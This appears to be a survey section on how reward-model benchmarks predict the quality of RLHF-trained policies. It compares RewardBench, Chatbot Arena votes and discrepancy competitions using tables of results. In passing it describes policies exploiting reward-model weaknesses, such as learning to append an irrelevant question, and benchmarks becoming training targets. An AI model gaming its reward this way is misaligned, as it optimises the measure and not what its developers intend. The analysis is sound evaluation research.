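Reward variance also depends on the policy, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that gave the highest gold reward varied with the starting policy. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but these gains did not carry over to the gold reward.

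Best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This may partly explain why, in Wen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy predicted the results of best-of-N better than those of PPO.

### Policies judged by people

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured policies by human votes. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, comparing responses from 20 language models. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, in areas such as maths and code, each with 32 responses from a single language model. Language models made the errors in this part without being asked to.

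The team then trained nine policies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each of nine reward models. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they paired its top-ranked response to each prompt (the winner) with a lower-ranked one (the loser), then trained a policy on these pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who didn't know which model they were judging, cast 12,190 votes on the policies' responses over six days in September 2024.

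The table compares each reward model's scores on the older votes with the Arena score of the policy trained with it. System ranking is the rank correlation between the reward model's ordering of the 20 language models and the voters' ordering.

| Reward model | Agreement with votes | System ranking | Arena score of its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.932 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.905 | 1209 |
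| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.761 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.690 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 0.892 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.881 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.955 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.764 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.860 | 1172 |
| Length alone | 59.8% | 0.335 | – |
| No further training | – | – | 1178 |

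Four of the nine policies scored below the model they started from, although these differences are within the margin of error of about 10 points. The best and worst policies are only 44 points apart, which on the usual scale for such scores means that voters would choose the best over the worst about 56% of the time.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed least with individual votes but ranked the 20 language models most accurately. This can happen because the ranking averages over prompts. Suppose voters prefer System 1's response to System 2's on 60% of prompts, and a reward model prefers it on a random 60%. The reward model ranks the two systems correctly, yet it agrees with the voters on only 52% of prompts (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). In training, the reward model has to distinguish between responses to the same prompt, so random choices like these would improve the policy very little.

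Across the nine reward models, how well a model ranked the systems had almost no correlation with the Arena scores of the trained policies. Of all the measures on the human votes, agreement on individual pairs predicted those scores best. For example, InternLM2-7B-Reward ranked the systems less well than another reward model but agreed with more of the individual votes, and the policy trained with it scored 31 points higher. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark.

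This is some evidence that accuracy predicts the quality of the trained model, but it is limited. The correlation between the agreement and Arena columns in the table is 0.71, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9. Without the two Athene models, which some of the same researchers had built, it falls to 0.28. The rule that prefers the longer response also agreed with more votes than the OffsetBias model did, even though that model was used to train one of the better policies.

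Arena scores may also be only weakly related to correctness. The policy trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward ranked third, even though that reward model preferred the working program in only 44% of code pairs, which is worse than guessing.

Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the Arena score of the policy trained with it better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area in which the reward model is weak. However, the improvement is small, and they already had the Arena scores when they looked for the best way to combine the categories.

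### How well other benchmarks predict policies

Among these nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with Arena scores. *Think Twice* (2025) lists scores on three benchmarks for five of the nine models. The third benchmark, RMB, uses prompts from real users and also tests choices among more than two responses.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Arena score of its policy |
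|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6 | 67.1 | 67.1 | 1204 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 1176 |
| InternLM2-20B | 90.2 | 68.3 | 62.9 | 1173 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 67.3 | 60.2 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 92.0 | 69.5 | 69.9 | 1172 |

The reward model that trained the best of these policies scored lowest on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. The other four policies are too close together to rank, so the table can't show which benchmark best predicts policy quality. A developer who picked the highest score would have chosen a different reward model from each benchmark, and never the one that trained the best policy.

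Correlations should also be low when researchers compare only leading reward models, whose accuracies are similar. Suppose accuracy correlates at 0.7 with policy quality across reward models whose accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points. If a study includes only models with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same relationship produces a correlation of about 0.19. This probably lowered the correlation of 0.366 that *R-Align* (2026) found between accuracy and policy performance, since its generative reward models all scored between 73% and 76%. The paper's own measure, which also considers whether the model's stated reasons are sound, had a correlation of 0.947 with policy performance. That fits the RightDiff finding that judges can reach correct verdicts without matching evidence, but researchers who didn't design the measure still need to confirm the result.

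*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, compared with 0.14 or less for two other benchmarks of personal preferences. The published figures are consistent with a comparison of six reward models. With six models, the standard error is about 0.45, so these results can't distinguish the three benchmarks from one another or from chance.

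Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate strongly with best-of-N performance, but describe the scores as only a helpful signal for PPO. In their PPO experiments, performance could drop substantially if the reward model and the policy came from different families of language models. They conclude that choosing the top reward model on a leaderboard doesn't ensure a good policy, which agrees with Razin and colleagues' result that the best reward model depends on the policy.

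Another approach gives more weight to the errors that matter for training. Misranking two responses does little harm, for example, if the policy never writes either one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each misranking by its expected harm to policy-gradient training. Across three families of language models, the weighted accuracy usually predicted policy performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

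### Testing reward models where they disagree

Two reward models agree on most pairs, and those pairs reveal nothing about which model is better. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, therefore label only the pairs on which two models differ most. They rescale each model's rewards to run from 0 to 1 and compute

$$D = \big|\,[s_A(y_1) - s_A(y_2)] - [s_B(y_1) - s_B(y_2)]\,\big|$$

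where s_A and s_B are the rescaled rewards from models A and B. If A scores two responses 0.9 and 0.2 and B scores them 0.3 and 0.6, then D is |0.7 − (−0.3)| = 1.0.

The team took 1,000 prompts from six public benchmarks, had a language model rewrite them, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. They compared each of ten reward models with every other and kept the ten response pairs with the largest D for each of the 45 pairings, 450 in all. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better response in each pair. A reward model got a point when it agreed with Claude and the other didn't, and the team ranked the reward models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the points.

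Labelling every pair would have taken 10,000 judgments. The ranking was also stable over five runs with new prompts and responses, much more so than a ranking based on randomly chosen pairs. But the stable ranking differs sharply from the RewardBench 2 ranking. The table shows seven of the ten models.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 average | Agreement with Claude in the competition |
|---|---|---|
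| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 24.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 37.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 74.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 91.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 26.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 44.1% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.32. The model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 finished last of the ten in the competition.

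The ten figures measure only how the models compare with one another on disputed pairs. When two models rank a pair in opposite ways, exactly one of them agrees with Claude, so the average over all the models has to be about 50%, however good they are. The actual average is 49.9%. A score of 24.9% therefore does not mean that a model misjudges three-quarters of ordinary pairs.

The formula for D can also favor models with widely spread rewards. If A's gap is 0.8 and B's is −0.1 on one pair, D is 0.9, while gaps of 0.4 and −0.4 on another pair give a D of 0.8. The competition would pick the first pair because its D is larger, although B's rewards for that pair are nearly equal and B may lose a point for a near-tie. A single extreme reward can squeeze the rest of a model's rescaled rewards together, so this effect could be much larger for some models than for others.

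Three researchers also judged 200 of the disputed pairs, and the majority agreed with Claude on 94.5% of them. Annotators usually agree on only about 73% of preference pairs, so most of the disputed pairs were probably easy for people, and the competition may mainly detect obvious errors.

Some disagreements were about taste, however. In one, both responses explain that lemmings don't throw themselves off cliffs in groups and that a 1958 Disney film spread the myth. Claude preferred the more comprehensive response, while a Skywork model gave the shorter one a higher score. Luo and colleagues describe such choices as a bias towards short answers. The developers of the three Skywork-Reward-V2 models had tried to keep them from favouring longer responses, so the models' low rank may partly reflect a disagreement with Claude about how much detail to give.

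Luo and colleagues didn't train any policies, so they can't say whether their ranking predicts policy quality better than RewardBench 2 does. The only relevant evidence is discouraging, because their top-ranked model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, is one of the reward models whose policies scored no better than the untrained policy in Frick and colleagues' experiment.

### Constructed errors and published tests

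Frick and colleagues object to tests with planted errors because a policy in training may not make errors of that kind. Razin and colleagues' results support this concern. Of the five reward models they compared, the one trained only on the public dataset was the most accurate on that dataset's responses (76.2%) and the least accurate on the policy's own responses (58.7%). They found that such reward models are poor at training a policy and tend to cause over-optimization.

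Wen and colleagues found much less of a problem. Results on RewardBench's original pairs, many of which contain constructed or selected errors, had a rank correlation of 0.753 with best-of-N outcomes, compared with 0.644 for pairs sampled from the policy itself. For PPO, the policy's own responses were slightly better predictors, at 0.648 against 0.610. The two experiments may differ because the researchers made their reward models in different ways. Flipping labels at random makes a model worse on every kind of response, so almost any set of pairs will reveal the damage. Training on responses from different sources changes which responses a model judges accurately, so the choice of test responses matters much more.

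An error that is rare before training can also become common during it. Few summaries end with an irrelevant "What should I do?", but if the reward model gives higher scores to summaries that do, the policy will learn to add the question. A developer can detect this preference before training with a constructed pair, while a sample of the starting policy's responses might contain no examples. This applies only to errors that the policy can learn during training, so the developer still needs to check which ones appear in its output.

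Published tests can also become training targets, as Malik and colleagues suspected of RewardBench. That would explain the negative correlation between RewardBench scores and Arena scores, but the correlation could also be due to chance, given the narrow range of leading models. Training on the test could also explain why RewardBench 2's top model fell in the discrepancy competition, but so could differences in taste.

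Frick and colleagues can reduce this risk by collecting fresh votes from Chatbot Arena, and a discrepancy competition can use new prompts each time. A developer could still train a reward model to imitate voters' habits or Claude's preferences, which would raise its score on every new version. Luo and colleagues did something similar when they trained a reward model further on 4,500 disputed pairs labelled by Claude. Its average on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8 to 59.9. It gained 7.1 points on Ties and 4.5 on maths but lost 5.4 on Focus. Disputed pairs are evidently useful for training, but a reward model trained on Claude's labels would need a different judge in the next competition.
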